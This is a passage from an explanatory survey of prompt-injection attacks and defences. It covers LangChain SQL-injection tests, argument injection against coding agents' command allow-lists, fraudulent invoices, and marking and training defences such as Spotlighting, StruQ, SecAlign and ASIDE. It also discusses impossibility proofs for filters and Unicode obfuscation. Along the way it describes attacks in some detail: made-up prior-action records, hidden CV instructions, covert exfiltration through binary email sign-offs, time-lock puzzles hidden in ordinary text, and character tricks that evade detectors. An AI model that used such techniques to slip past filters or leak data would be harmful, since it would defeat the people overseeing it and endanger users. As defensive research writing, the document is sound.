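In *From Prompt Injections to SQL Injection Attacks*, Pedro, Carreira and colleagues (2023) tested this design on a job-listings site. The chatbot used LangChain, which sends the user's question to a model, runs the query the model writes and returns the results to the model for an answer. With LangChain's standard instructions, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 wrote whatever query the user wanted. An attacker who knew no SQL could change somebody's phone number by asking in plain English.

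The researchers then instructed the model never to change the database, but got round this by adding a made-up record of an earlier, successful deletion to their request. They also instructed it to show users only their own data, and got round that by claiming to be another user. Both attacks worked in all 30 attempts.

Two of their defences don't depend on the model at all. The first gives the chatbot a database account that can read but not write. The second rewrites every query so that it can see only the current user's rows. If user 5 gets the model to ask for everyone's email address, the database receives something like this:

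`SELECT email FROM (SELECT * FROM users WHERE user_id = 5) AS own_rows`

The inner query runs first, so the outer one can return only one address. In a third defence, a second model checks the query results for hostile text before the first model reads them.

| Attack | Read-only account | Rewritten query | Second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| User deletes a table or changes a record | Stops it | No effect | No effect |
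| User reads other people's data | No effect | Stops it | No effect |
| Stored text makes the chatbot change a victim's email address | Stops it | No effect | Stopped it in the tests |
| Stored text makes the chatbot give a false answer | No effect | No effect | Stopped it in the tests |

The attacks are now old, and similar ones failed when Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian tried them against newer models. The first two defences are still worthwhile because they work however the model behaves, and rewriting a query took less than two milliseconds on average. In the last row, however, the harm never passes through a sink. The chatbot runs a permitted query and then misreports the result, so only a check that reads the text could detect the problem. Pedro and colleagues regard the second model as only a partial defence because it is also open to injection.

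### Lists of allowed commands

Coding agents often run shell commands. To avoid constant interruptions, many keep a list of commands that may run without the user's approval, such as those for searching files or viewing a project's history. Trail of Bits' *Prompt injection to RCE in AI agents* (2025) describes how the security company bypassed this protection in three popular products, which it does not name. RCE, or remote code execution, means running a program of the attacker's choice on someone else's machine.

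The weakness is argument injection, where an attacker who can add an option after an approved command's name may change what the command does.

- The first product allowed a command that runs a project's tests. One of its options names another program to run the tests through, and the researchers named a shell.
- The second product blocked the best-known dangerous options. The researchers found an approved command that could write a file and another that could run one, and used them in turn.
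- The third product had no general command tool. Its file-search tool placed the model's search text directly into a command. The researchers asked the agent to search for text that began with a hyphen, and the search program read it as an option.

All three attacks needed only one prompt, and Trail of Bits says the same prompts also work when placed in a code comment or a repository file. Most such agents run commands without a shell, which disables the symbols that join one command to another. This precaution is sensible, but it doesn't affect the options passed to an approved program, because the program interprets those itself.

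The third fault has a simple remedy. Many command-line programs treat everything after a double hyphen as plain values, so the developer can write the command in this form:

`search -- [text from the model]`

The double hyphen works much like the placeholder in a parameterised query. It doesn't help in the first two products, where the model chose the options as well as the values. Common tools have hundreds of options between them, and Trail of Bits considers it impractical to filter them all.

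Filters that search a command for forbidden patterns can also fail when a shell runs the command. Adversa AI, another security company, points out that the filter checks the raw text, but the shell expands that text and removes quotation marks before running it. The filter may therefore approve a different command from the one that runs. Canonicalisation solves this problem for encoded characters, but a shell's rules are much harder to reproduce.

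These controls are still necessary with stronger models. AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* describes an attack on two command-line coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, running 2026 models that included Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. The user only had to ask the agent to assess an outside library's code. Prompt injections then led the agent to run the attacker's code.

### Sandboxes

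A sandbox limits which files, network connections and other resources a program can reach, so developers don't have to predict which option or wording an attacker will use. Trail of Bits considers it the most effective defence. Developers can run the agent's commands in a container, which has its own file system, or use restrictions built into the operating system.

The strength of the sandbox matters. Five of the 34 vulnerabilities AgentFuzz found required escaping limits on the code the agent could run. One of the researchers' methods was to reach forbidden Python functions through indirect references, which works against limits inside the programming language but not, by itself, against a container. Even a sound container protects only what is outside it. Liu and colleagues note that an attacker could still steal the key the agent uses to pay for its language model, or delete data the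 agent can reach.

Network rules can close some of the remaining routes. A rule that allowed only the concert pages would have stopped TicketOracle's tool from reaching the administrative service, whatever the model had output. But a sandbox has to permit whatever the agent needs for its work. The email assistant has to connect to the mail server, and an attacker can use that connection to send out a login code.

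### A valid call that does the wrong thing

All these checks can pass a call that harms the user. In one of Pedro and colleagues' attacks, text in a job advert made the chatbot replace a victim's email address with the attacker's, as a way to take over the account. The query was correct SQL, and the site might run the same one for a user who really had changed address. The read-only database account could stop the attack because that chatbot didn't need to change records, but an assistant that updates customers' details needs write access and can't have that protection.

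An authorisation check can work where other checks fail. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian describe a real shop's chatbot that looked up orders by number. Anyone could enter another customer's order number and receive that person's email and delivery address. The number had the right format and the query only read data, so neither a schema nor a read-only account would have prevented this. The chatbot lacked a check that the order belonged to the person asking, which ordinary code can do using the login.

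Payments are harder to check because users may pay anyone. Suppose the email assistant can also pay bills, and the user asks it to pay the invoice from Harlow Print. An attacker has sent a convincing copy of the invoice with a different account number, and the assistant sends the money to that account.

| Check | What it asks | Result for the attacker's payment |
|---|---|---|
| Schema | Is this a well-formed account number and a positive amount? | Passes |
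| Parameterised query | Can the values change the bank's database command? | Passes |
| Allowed tools | May the assistant make payments? | Passes |
| Sandbox | Is the connection to the user's bank? | Passes |
| Authorisation | Does the user own the account that pays? | Passes |
| List of known payees | Has the user approved this account before? | Blocked, as is every first payment to an honest supplier |

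A limit on the amount would reduce the loss but would not detect the fraud. Recording that the account number came from an email, as some agent designs do, would not be enough either, because the genuine invoice also arrived by email. To tell the two invoices apart, the code would need a record of which account belongs to Harlow Print, and the tool call doesn't contain that information.

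## Why can text for a language model not be escaped like a database query?

A well-formed payment to the wrong account passes the checks in ordinary code because the mistake happened earlier, when the model treated a false invoice as genuine. Developers would prefer to stop untrusted text from influencing what the model does at all, as a parameterised query stops a customer's name from being run as a database command. Several methods that attempt this lower the risk, but none gives the guarantee that a parameterised query does.

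### A surname and a CV

Suppose a recruitment company stores applicants' details in a database and uses a language model to score their CVs. One attacker types a SQL command into the surname search box. Another adds an instruction for the model to a CV, in white text on a white background, to approve the applicant for interview.

| | Database search | CV scoring |
|---|---|---|
| The developer writes | A command with a placeholder for the surname | An instruction to score the CV against the job's requirements |
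| The attacker supplies | A "surname" that contains a SQL command | A CV that contains a hidden instruction |
| The program sends | The command, with the surname kept separate | One text that contains both the instruction and the CV |
| What happens next | The database compares the surname with the stored names | The model predicts what should follow the whole text |
| Result | No match | The hidden line may get the applicant an interview |

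The database fixes the command before it uses the surname, but a language model has no separate step for fixing the command. Software splits the whole text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model repeatedly predicts the next token from all the earlier ones. The developer's instruction and the hidden line both become tokens in the same sequence.

Escaping doesn't help because in English no particular character turns a sentence into an instruction. A developer could invent a mark that means "the next sentence is only data", but the model would have to learn its meaning and might still sometimes follow an instruction in the marked sentence.

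Telephone companies once had a similar problem, which *StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) describes. Early payphones signalled the end of a call with a 2600-hertz tone on the same channel as the caller's voice, so people could make free calls by playing that tone into the handset, even with a toy whistle from a cereal box. The companies later moved the control signals to a separate channel. Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, would like the same for language models, but see no straightforward way to add a second channel to current designs.

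### The confused deputy

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) on 8 December 2025, NCSC technical director David C argues that comparing the two is dangerous. SQL injection has a complete remedy, so developers who think of prompt injection in the same way may expect it to have one too. But a language model has no inherent distinction between instructions and data, and training the model or marking the text only adds one on top. David C therefore calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy".

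The older term, "confused deputy", comes from Hardy, in *The Confused Deputy* (1988). Hardy describes a fault at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers:

1. A compiler, which translates programmers' code, had permission to write files in its own directory so that it could record usage statistics there.
2. The company kept its billing records in the same directory.
3. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user named the billing file.
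4. The operating system checked the compiler's permission, not the user's, and let it overwrite the records.

The compiler had authority from both the company and the user, and could not indicate which it was using. Hardy's remedy was a capability, a reference that identifies a file and grants permission to write to it. The company would give the compiler a capability for the statistics file, and the user would supply one for the debugging output. A user without a capability for the billing file could no longer make the compiler write to it.

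The recruiting model can approve applicants on the company's behalf, but it also reads text written by applicants, who have no authority to approve anyone. Tymshare's designers could attach the user's permission to the file name because the name arrived through a known input. But the model combines the company's text with the applicant's before it produces a score, and the score doesn't show which text influenced it.

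David C advises developers to reduce how often attacks succeed and how much damage they do, and not to use a language model where the remaining risk is unacceptable. The article is less consistent about whether a remedy is possible, stating in one place that prompt injection "may never be totally mitigated" and in another that the risk can't be removed. The first claim is better supported. Predicting the next token doesn't by itself enforce a boundary, but a model's predictions depend on the whole text, including any marks that show where the CV begins, so it could learn to respect them.

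### Marking the untrusted text

Hines and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, call their family of marking methods Spotlighting. They tested three:

- **Delimiting** puts a symbol before and after the document and instructs the model to obey nothing in between.
- **Datamarking** replaces the spaces in the document with a special character, so that the mark runs all the way through.
- **Encoding** converts the document into a code such as base64, which a capable model can read without a separate decoding step.

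The researchers wrote 1,000 documents, each with an injection that told the model to reply with a single keyword. Without a defence, about 60 per cent of these attacks succeeded when GPT-3.5 Turbo summarised the documents. A warning in the instructions made little difference, and adding delimiters cut the rate by about half. Datamarking reduced it to 3.1 per cent and encoding to zero. But encoding made GPT-3.5 Turbo much worse at ordinary tasks, while the more capable GPT-4 could still do most of them well.

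Hines and colleagues advise against plain delimiters, because an attacker who knows the closing symbol can put it in the document and make the text that follows appear to be outside the marked section. They suggest using a new random marker for every request. Five characters drawn from a set of 30 give 30⁵, or 24.3 million, possible markers, so an attacker is very unlikely to guess the right one. But a persuasive request can work even from inside the marked text, which is probably why delimiters barely lowered VeriGrey's success on AgentDojo.

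It is also unclear why datamarking works. Hines and colleagues suspect that it makes the source of the text more obvious, but they have no clear explanation. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a version that inserts marks every eight characters in an email. It worked mainly by breaking up the tokens in phrases that trigger an attack. If that is the main reason datamarking works, the marks partly garble the attack instead of showing the model where the data begins. Microsoft (2025) uses Spotlighting alongside other defences, including tools that detect injections.

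Another defence in the VeriGrey tests repeats the user's request after every tool result. This makes the user's instruction the most recent one but doesn't mark anything as data, and it helps little against an attack that presents its goal as part of the user's task.

### Training the model to respect the marks

StruQ, the system that Chen, Piet and colleagues built, combines marks that an attacker can't forge with a model trained to respect them. The application supplies the instruction and the data separately, and then:

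1. Ordinary code joins them, using separators made from tokens reserved for this purpose.
2. The code deletes anything in the data that would produce a reserved token. It repeats this until nothing is left to delete, because removing one separator can join the two halves of another.
3. The model answers. Its training examples include many with a second instruction in the data, and the sample answers ignore that instruction.

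The first two steps are much like escaping and are just as dependable. The third depends on what the model has learned. The researchers tested it on 208 tasks by adding an instruction to print a fixed word. These are the shares of tasks on which the attack worked against Llama 7B, a small open model:

| Attack | Without StruQ | With StruQ |
|---|---|---|
| The instruction alone | 6% | 0% |
| A fake answer to the original task, then the instruction, with copied separators | 96% | 0% |
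| Text that another language model wrote for each task | 97% | 9% |
| A string calculated from the model's gradients for each task (GCG) | 97% | 58% |

The first two attacks used one handwritten text per task, while the last two searched for a text that worked. The quality of the model's ordinary answers hardly changed.

Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *SecAlign*, attribute StruQ's weakness to its training. Let *x* be a text that contains an injection, *y*ᵥ the answer to the real instruction and *y*ᵢ the answer to the injected one. StruQ's training minimises

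−log *p*(*y*ᵥ | *x*)

This training makes the right answer more likely but includes no examples of the wrong one. SecAlign uses both, training the model to prefer the right answer (*y*ᵥ) to the wrong one (*y*ᵢ). Across five models, handwritten attacks never succeeded, and attacks that searched for a working text mostly succeeded less than 10 per cent of the time. *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) points out that the published figures for both systems come mainly from tests of one injected instruction. Its own tests with GCG gave markedly different results.

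*The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024) extends the idea to more than two levels. It compares a language model to an operating system that runs every program with full privileges, and proposes training the model to follow the more privileged instruction when two conflict. The developer's message ranks above the user's, which ranks above tool results. OpenAI used this training in GPT-4o mini. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) proposes five levels and penalises violations at higher levels more heavily. It describes earlier published methods as stopping at three or four levels.

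A model trained this way depends on correct labels. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) notes that even ordinary training data reinforces the hierarchy, because models in recorded conversations nearly always follow the developer's message. Text with a privileged label therefore gains influence, whoever wrote it. Some attacks exploit this by formatting text inside a tool's result to look like a more privileged message.

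### Measuring the separation

Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*, define separation by moving one extra instruction, which they call a probe, between the two parts of the input. If *s* is the instruction, *d* the data and *x* the probe, the score is

sep = E[*D*(*g*(*s*, *x* + *d*), *g*(*s* + *x*, *d*))]

Here *g* gives the probabilities of the model's possible outputs, *D* measures how much two sets of probabilities differ, and E is the average over many examples. A model that simply joined its two inputs would behave the same wherever the probe was, so it would score zero.

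Nobody can calculate this exactly for a real model, so the researchers built a test called SEP, with 9,160 examples. In one, the model must judge whether a comment about a product launch is positive or negative. The comment also contains a probe, a question asking what a group of crows is called. If "murder" appears in the output, the model has almost certainly answered the question instead of treating it as part of the comment.

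Utility is the share of all probes that the model answers when they are in the instruction. The separation score is the share of those answered probes that the model does not answer when they are in the data. The table gives separation first and utility in brackets.

| Model | Ordinary prompt | Best prompt found | After further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 20.8% (83.3%) | 95.3% (96.6%) | Not tested |
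| GPT-3.5 | 56.6% (79.2%) | 89.5% (83.2%) | Not tested |
| Llama 3 8B | 30.8% (86.0%) | 49.8% (74.0%) | 98.4% (51.6%) |
| Average of seven open models | 37.5% (67.8%) | 52.6% (62.3%) | 95.5% (50.0%) |

With an ordinary prompt, GPT-4 answered about 7,600 probes when they were placed in the instruction and about 6,000 of the same probes when they were placed in the data. Larger models did not score better than smaller ones, perhaps because they can more easily do two tasks at once. The scores were low partly because the test put the data in the user's message, where developers train models to expect requests.

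Further training gave the open models high separation, but they then answered only half of the probes they were supposed to answer. A better prompt improved GPT-4 on both measures, although GPT-4 had also helped write the test examples, which may have given it an advantage. Even with that prompt, it answered about 400 probes placed in the data.

### Marking the tokens themselves

Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, change how the model represents data. A language model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, before it does anything else. Normally the word "approve" gets the same vector in a CV as in the recruiter's instruction. ASIDE rotates the vector of every data token by 90 degrees, which means swapping the numbers in each pair and reversing one sign:

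(*x*₁, *x*₂, *x*₃, *x*₄, …) → (−*x*₂, *x*₁, −*x*₄, *x*₃, …)

The application's code selects which tokens to rotate, so nothing the applicant writes can prevent the rotation. The model needs some further training to use the difference between rotated and unrotated tokens. The researchers used about 52,000 ordinary examples, with no attacks among them.

ASIDE raised separation scores by between 12 and 44 points over versions of the same models that were trained on the same examples but used separators and a prompt to mark the data. For Qwen3 8B, separation rose from 45.3 to 71.4 per cent and utility from 58.9 to 66.3 per cent. Mistral 7B had the largest gain in separation, but its utility fell to 25.3 per cent.

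The average success rate per attack attempt also fell, from 14.7 to 4.9 per cent on one set of injections in ordinary text and from 45.6 to 28.1 per cent on a harder set. To check that the rotation was responsible, the researchers gave the injected words unrotated vectors, and the model followed the injected instructions almost twice as often.

ASIDE is closer than the other methods to a placeholder because its mark is not part of the text. But a model can still obey rotated text, whereas a database can't run a placeholder's value as a command. The tests covered small models and single exchanges, so the scores may not apply to a current agent that calls tools over many steps.

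### Could a learned boundary be reliable enough?

A defence can be useful even if it can't guarantee that every attack will fail. Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues treat resistance to injection as a preference that a model can learn, like a preference for polite answers. They report that a 70-billion-parameter open model, trained with an improved version of SecAlign, resists attacks better than existing industry products. If such training keeps improving, failures might become rare enough to be acceptable for many uses.

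How rare successful injections need to be depends on the number of attempts and the possible damage. If an injection works once in 1,000 attempts, an applicant who submits one CV is unlikely to succeed, and a recruiter will probably read the CV before the interview. An attacker who sends 1,000 emails to assistants that can make payments has a 63 per cent chance of at least one success, if the attempts are independent.

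A trained model's measured failure rate is also less certain than the odds of guessing a random marker, which are one in 24.3 million whatever the attacker writes. The failure rate is an average over the tested texts, and an attacker can look for others. This is a good reason to combine a learned boundary with limits on what the agent may do.

### Instructions that the agent should follow

Even a perfect boundary between instructions and data would get in the way of some tasks. Suppose a user asks a coding agent to install a project from the internet. The project's README lists the packages to install and the commands to run. The file comes from a stranger, so it should be treated as data, but the agent can't do the job without following its instructions.

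The same email can call for different behaviour depending on the request. In an example from Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues, a model is told to summarise some emails and not to follow any instructions in them. One email, from Daniel, asks the reader to confirm receipt, and the model sends the confirmation. This is a mistake, although nobody has attacked the model. If the user had asked it to deal with Daniel's email, sending the confirmation would have been right.

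A database doesn't have this problem because a surname never needs to act as a command. Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues don't address it either, since ASIDE assumes that the application can label the data in advance. The instruction hierarchy is more flexible, because the model can follow the README's steps as long as they don't conflict with the user's request. But a malicious package among those steps, like the one in a skill that VeriGrey rewrote for OpenClaw, doesn't obviously conflict with a request to install the project.

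## Is there a proof that no filter can catch every malicious instruction?

A developer who can't rely on the model to ignore a malicious package in a README may try to stop the file from reaching the model. A filter labels text as malicious or harmless before the agent reads it, while a sanitiser removes or rewrites the suspect part and passes on the rest. A filter can catch every malicious instruction by blocking everything, but researchers have proved in several ways that no filter can catch them all and still let harmless text through. Each proof makes assumptions that a real agent may not meet.

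### Inputs as a language

Language-theoretic security treats the inputs that a program should accept as a formal language. The program then needs a recogniser, which is code that accepts every string in the language and rejects all others. Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues, in *The Halting Problems of Network Stack Insecurity*, argue that a program is only as secure as its input language is simple. They use the Chomsky hierarchy, which ranks languages by the machine needed to recognise them:

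| Class of language | Example | What a recogniser needs |
|---|---|---|
| Regular | Dates in a fixed format | A fixed amount of memory |
| Context-free | Brackets nested to any depth | A stack that grows with the nesting |
| Context-sensitive | ASN.1, a format used in security certificates | Memory in proportion to the input's length |
| Recursively enumerable | Programs that eventually stop | A general computer, which may never reach an answer |

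Sanitisation often fails because the recogniser is too weak for the language. For example, developers check SQL with regular expressions, which can't follow nested structures. Sassaman and colleagues recommend defining the small part of SQL that an application needs and generating a parser for it. They also claim that SQL became impossible to validate once it allowed recursive queries, which is too strong if "valid" means grammatical. A parser can still check the grammar of such a query, but no program can work out in general what the query will do.

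A filter for an agent's email has to recognise text that would make the agent do harm. Checking the grammar isn't enough, because whether the text causes harm depends on what the agent does with it.

The same article warns that two programs can interpret the same input differently. In one example, a certificate listed several website names. The OpenSSL library returned only the first, Internet Explorer accepted the certificate for two banks' sites, and Firefox accepted it for any site. A filter and a model can disagree in the same way. If the model can read base64 and the filter can't, the filter may approve an instruction it hasn't decoded.

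### Text judged by what it would do

Alan Turing proved that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Rice's theorem extends this to every non-trivial question about what a program computes. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) applies the theorem to language models. Text can describe a program, so filtering text by what that program would do is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can do it correctly in every case.

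Suppose a perfect filter could always tell whether an email would make the assistant forward a login code. The contradiction arises as follows:

1. Take any program that sends nothing itself.
2. Write an email that asks the assistant to carry out this program and then forward the code.
3. An assistant that obeys exactly will forward the code if the program stops, and never forward it if the program runs for ever.
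4. The filter's label therefore reveals whether the program stops. It would do so for every program, which Turing proved impossible.

For instance, the program might search for an odd number that equals the sum of its smaller divisors, and mathematicians don't know whether one exists. A filter could guess right about this email, but no filter could guess right about every email of this kind.

*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) gives a general form of the result for filters on a model's output. If the model can produce any finite text, an error-free filter exists if and only if an algorithm can decide which texts are forbidden. If no algorithm can, every filter makes infinitely many mistakes, and one that blocks every forbidden text also blocks infinitely many harmless ones. This remains true when the filter is itself a language model.

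A real assistant doesn't behave as step 3 requires, because it would stop long before finishing most programs. Amer and colleagues point out that the proof needs a reader with unlimited time and memory who carries out every program exactly. They warn that an agent does not become such a reader just by reading documents.

A limit on text length also makes the problem decidable, because there are then finitely many texts and a complete list of correct labels exists in principle. The list would be too long to write out, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ texts of 1,000 tokens. But if the agent always stops after a set number of steps, a filter could run a copy of it in a sandbox and record what it does. This would take as much computation as the agent's own run, and the agent might act differently the next time.

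Glukhov and colleagues accept that undecidability does not strictly apply to real computers. They cite the long struggle to detect malware as evidence that the problem is still hard in practice.

### Encoded and divided requests

The second theorem does cover texts of limited length, but only those the model produces. It assumes that the model can apply any reversible code a user describes, and that the filter has no information about which codes the recipient can undo. Encoding a harmful text doesn't make it less harmful if the recipient can decode it. Any harmless text could be the encoded form of a harmful one, so the filter must block everything or allow everything.

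Suppose an attacker has taken over the email assistant, and a strict filter lets it send only two different messages, one ending "Kind regards" and the other "Best wishes". The attacker can use the first to mean 0 and the second to mean 1. A six-digit login code has a million possible values, which fit into 20 binary digits (2²⁰ = 1,048,576), so the attacker can send the code out in 20 emails.

A filter can defeat most other codes by rejecting whatever it can't decode, but it will also reject some legitimate messages. Glukhov and colleagues suggest allowing only sentences from an approved list, such as a summary that gives the sender of a meeting request and the date. An encrypted text would almost never match one of these. But the choice between approved sentences can still carry information, as the two endings do.

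An attacker can also split a harmful request into harmless pieces, which Glukhov and colleagues call a mosaic prompt. In their example, a user wants a program that secretly records what somebody types. In three separate conversations, the user asks for an email inviting the recipient to download an attachment, a function that saves keystrokes to a file, and a function that emails a file to a server. Each request has honest uses, and a filter that checks one conversation has no access to the others. The user must still know how to combine the pieces. Splitting a text into single letters, for example, would not help, because putting them in the right order requires already knowing the text.

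An attacker may be able to rely on the agent to combine the parts of a malicious instruction. For example, the attacker could send one email saying that the accountant has a new address and another asking for this month's invoices to go to the accountant. Honest people send both kinds of message, so a filter that reads one email at a time has little reason to block either. A filter that reads the agent's whole context could at least connect the new address with the request.

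### When the filter has less computing power than the model

Filters normally use much less compute than the models they protect. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that an attacker can exploit this difference if time-lock puzzles exist. A time-lock puzzle is quick to make but slow to solve, even with many computers working in parallel.

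One type, which Ron Rivest and colleagues introduced in 1996, uses repeated squaring. The maker multiplies two secret prime numbers, say 11 and 23, and publishes the product, 253. The solver starts with 3 and squares it 22 times, keeping only the remainder after division by 253 each time. The sequence begins 3, 9, 81, 236, 36 and ends at 81. In symbols, the solver has to find

3^(2²²) mod 253

The maker knows that 253 = 11 × 23, and so can replace the exponent with its remainder after division by (11 − 1) × (23 − 1) = 220. The exponent 2²² is 4,194,304, which leaves a remainder of 4, so the answer is 3⁴ = 81. This takes two squarings instead of 22. A real puzzle uses a product too large for anyone else to factor, and enough squarings to keep the solver busy for as long as the maker wants. Its security depends on the unproved assumption that no other shortcut exists.

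The attack also needs a way to hide the puzzle in an ordinary email. A language model chooses among likely next words with the help of random numbers, and the attacker can replace those numbers with a message in binary digits. Here is a tiny version with three equally likely pairs of words:

| Position | Digit 0 | Digit 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Greeting | Hello | Hi |
| Verb | received | got |
| Noun | invoice | bill |

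The digits 101 produce "Hi, I received the bill." Somebody who knows the table can read the digits back from the sentence. If the digits look random, the sentences are exactly as varied as innocent ones. The full attack runs as follows:

1. The attacker makes a puzzle and uses its answer as the key to encrypt a harmful instruction.
2. The attacker turns the puzzle and the encrypted instruction into an ordinary-looking email, as in the table.
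3. The filter may recover the digits, but it can't tell them from random ones without solving the puzzle, and it doesn't have time for that.
4. The model recovers the digits, solves the puzzle, decrypts the instruction and follows it.

A fast filter couldn't distinguish this email from innocent ones without breaking the puzzle, so it has to treat both kinds alike. Rejecting whatever it can't decode doesn't help, because the email reads normally.

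The attack depends on a model that takes step 4. Ball and colleagues build one that looks for a hidden puzzle in everything it reads, and they concede that this behaviour may be contrived. An ordinary email assistant would read a note about a bill without looking for a puzzle. The attacker could openly ask it to extract and solve the puzzle with a code tool, but then the filter could read that request. The theorem shows that no fast filter can protect every possible model, but it doesn't rule out a filter that protects a particular model.

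Ball and colleagues reply that contrived attacks have become real before. They cite a flaw in programs on the Ethereum blockchain that seemed theoretical until attackers used it to steal over $60 million in 2016. Their other theorems cover models that share a secret key with the attacker or publish a key of their own. A filter that can't break the encryption fails in those cases, even if it has more computing power than the model. These theorems would matter most if somebody had planted a backdoor in the model.

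A sanitiser that paraphrased the email would probably destroy the hidden digits. Another theorem covers filters that edit prompts, but only if the attacker can hide a message that survives those edits.

### Proofs from 2026 about prompt injection

Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, study sanitisers that rewrite prompts. They prove that a sanitiser can't have all three of these properties:

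- It gives similar prompts similar rewrites (continuity).
- It leaves safe prompts unchanged.
- It makes every result safe.

Suppose every prompt has a risk score, and only scores below 0.5 are safe. The filter passes prompts that score 0.49, 0.499 and 0.4999 unchanged. If the filter is continuous, it must also pass the unsafe prompt at exactly 0.5 unchanged.

A program has checked the proof, but developers can easily build filters that don't meet its conditions. The proof requires a filter to be continuous, and a sanitiser that deletes a suspect paragraph isn't, because it changes the text abruptly. Bhatt and colleagues also say the proof doesn't cover filters that reject prompts, checks on the model's output, or changes to the model.

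Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, ask whether a model can tell from its own internal vectors where a piece of text came from. If trusted and untrusted text are equally common, the best possible guess is wrong with probability

½(1 − TV)

TV, the total variation distance, measures how much the two sets of vectors differ, from 0 if they are distributed identically to 1 if they never overlap. At 0.98, the error is 1 per cent. For single tokens, some overlap is certain unless the model marks each token's origin, as ASIDE's rotation does. Deeper in the network, where the model has combined each token with its context, Pant and colleagues assume without proof that the vectors overlap. Their theorem also doesn't cover systems in which separate code decides whether to allow a tool call.

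A third argument applies more directly to agents because it concerns missing evidence, and it would hold even for a filter with unlimited computing power. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) gives the example of an email that asks for a travel refund and claims that the head of department has approved it. The claim may be true, or an attacker may have invented it. If the agent can't check, it has the same information in both cases and must pay with the same probability, *p*. It then pays the attacker with probability *p* and refuses the honest traveller with probability 1 − *p*. The two error rates add up to 100 per cent, so lowering one raises the other.

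This proof is conditional too. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian note that it doesn't show that such pairs of cases always exist, and messaging the head of department would distinguish these two. They expect unverifiable claims to become more common as agents work with less supervision, but this is a forecast, not part of the theorem. The false invoice from Harlow Print is a similar case. A better reader of invoices might still miss it, but a phone call to the supplier would expose it.

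### Average errors and limits on actions

A filter that misjudges infinitely many possible texts can still make mistakes rarely in use, because most possible texts are never sent to it. Amer and colleagues prove that for any fixed pattern of use and any error rate, however small, some filter blocks every forbidden text and blocks harmless texts less often than that rate. This filter approves the harmless texts on a long enough list of common ones and blocks everything else. The proof doesn't provide a way to compile the list, so only experiments can show how well an actual filter performs.

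An attacker doesn't follow the usual pattern of use. If one email in 1,000 comes from an attacker, 10 per cent of those get past the filter and succeed, and each success costs £5,000, the expected loss is at least 50p per email, however rarely the filter makes a mistake with ordinary email.

Actions can be easier to control than text. Amer and colleagues prove that a monitor can enforce a list of forbidden actions without error if it observes every action and can stop each one in time. The monitor only has to block a forbidden action when a program attempts it, not predict whether the program ever will. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) gives a machine-checked proof for agents that permanently lose their risky tools when they first read untrusted text. Under certain conditions, including that each injection triggers only one tool call, such an agent leaks only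 what an agent immune to injection would also leak.

Neither guarantee covers harmful content in a permitted action, such as a false sentence in a summary.

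## How well do filters that detect or remove injected instructions work?

The impossibility proofs don't rule out a filter that rarely makes mistakes in normal use, so developers have to measure how often their own filters fail. Most developers use one or more of three methods: ordinary code that cleans up unusual characters, trained classifiers, and sanitisers.

### Cleaning up characters

A language model reads the characters in a file, which may differ from what a person sees on the screen. The CV with white text on a white background is one example. *ResumeShield* (2026), a defence for systems that screen CVs, prepares each document in four steps:

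1. Parse the page and keep only what a browser would show, discarding hidden elements, comments and scripts.
2. Delete invisible formatting characters, and replace look-alike characters with the Latin letters they imitate.
3. Replace any passage that matches a list of known instruction patterns with a marker, so that a reviewer can see the removal.
4. Delete any copies of the boundary markers from the CV, then put the CV between real ones.

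The second step has to come before the third because a pattern for the word "ignore" won't match if an invisible character splits the word or if its "o" is a Greek letter. Ordinary programs convert input to a standard form before validating it for the same reason.

Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, gives attackers many ways to alter a text. Hackett, Birch and colleagues (2025), in *Bypassing Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Detection in LLM Guardrails*, tested twelve. Code can undo some of them, but the same step also changes legitimate text:

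| Alteration | Cleaning step | Legitimate text that also changes |
|---|---|---|
| Full-width letters | Compatibility normalisation, which replaces variants of a character with the plain form | 10² becomes 102 |
| Invisible characters between letters | Delete them | Many Persian words lose a character that their spelling requires |
| Text hidden in invisible "tag" characters | Delete them | The Scottish flag emoji becomes a plain black flag |
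| Text hidden in invisible "variation selectors" after an emoji | Delete them | Some Japanese names lose the correct form of a character |
| Look-alike letters | Replace them with Latin letters | The Russian name Вера (Vera) becomes Bepa |
| Added accents | Remove accents | German *schön* (beautiful) becomes *schon* (already) |
| Digits for letters, upside-down text, missing letters | No dependable rule | |

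Deleting every Unicode tag character removes any message hidden in those characters, but a filter must also delete the other characters that can hide text. Unicode does not class variation selectors as formatting characters, so a filter that deletes only formatting characters leaves variation selectors in place.

The damage matters little for a company that accepts only English CVs, but it would be serious for an assistant that reads mail in several languages. A narrower rule replaces look-alike letters only in words that mix alphabets, which leaves Вера unchanged. But it misses words such as "copy", which an attacker can write entirely in Cyrillic letters.

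A developer could instead clean only the copy that the filter checks and give the agent the original. This protects legitimate text, but if the cleaning step deletes a hidden message from the filter's copy, the filter approves the harmless remainder and the agent still receives the message.

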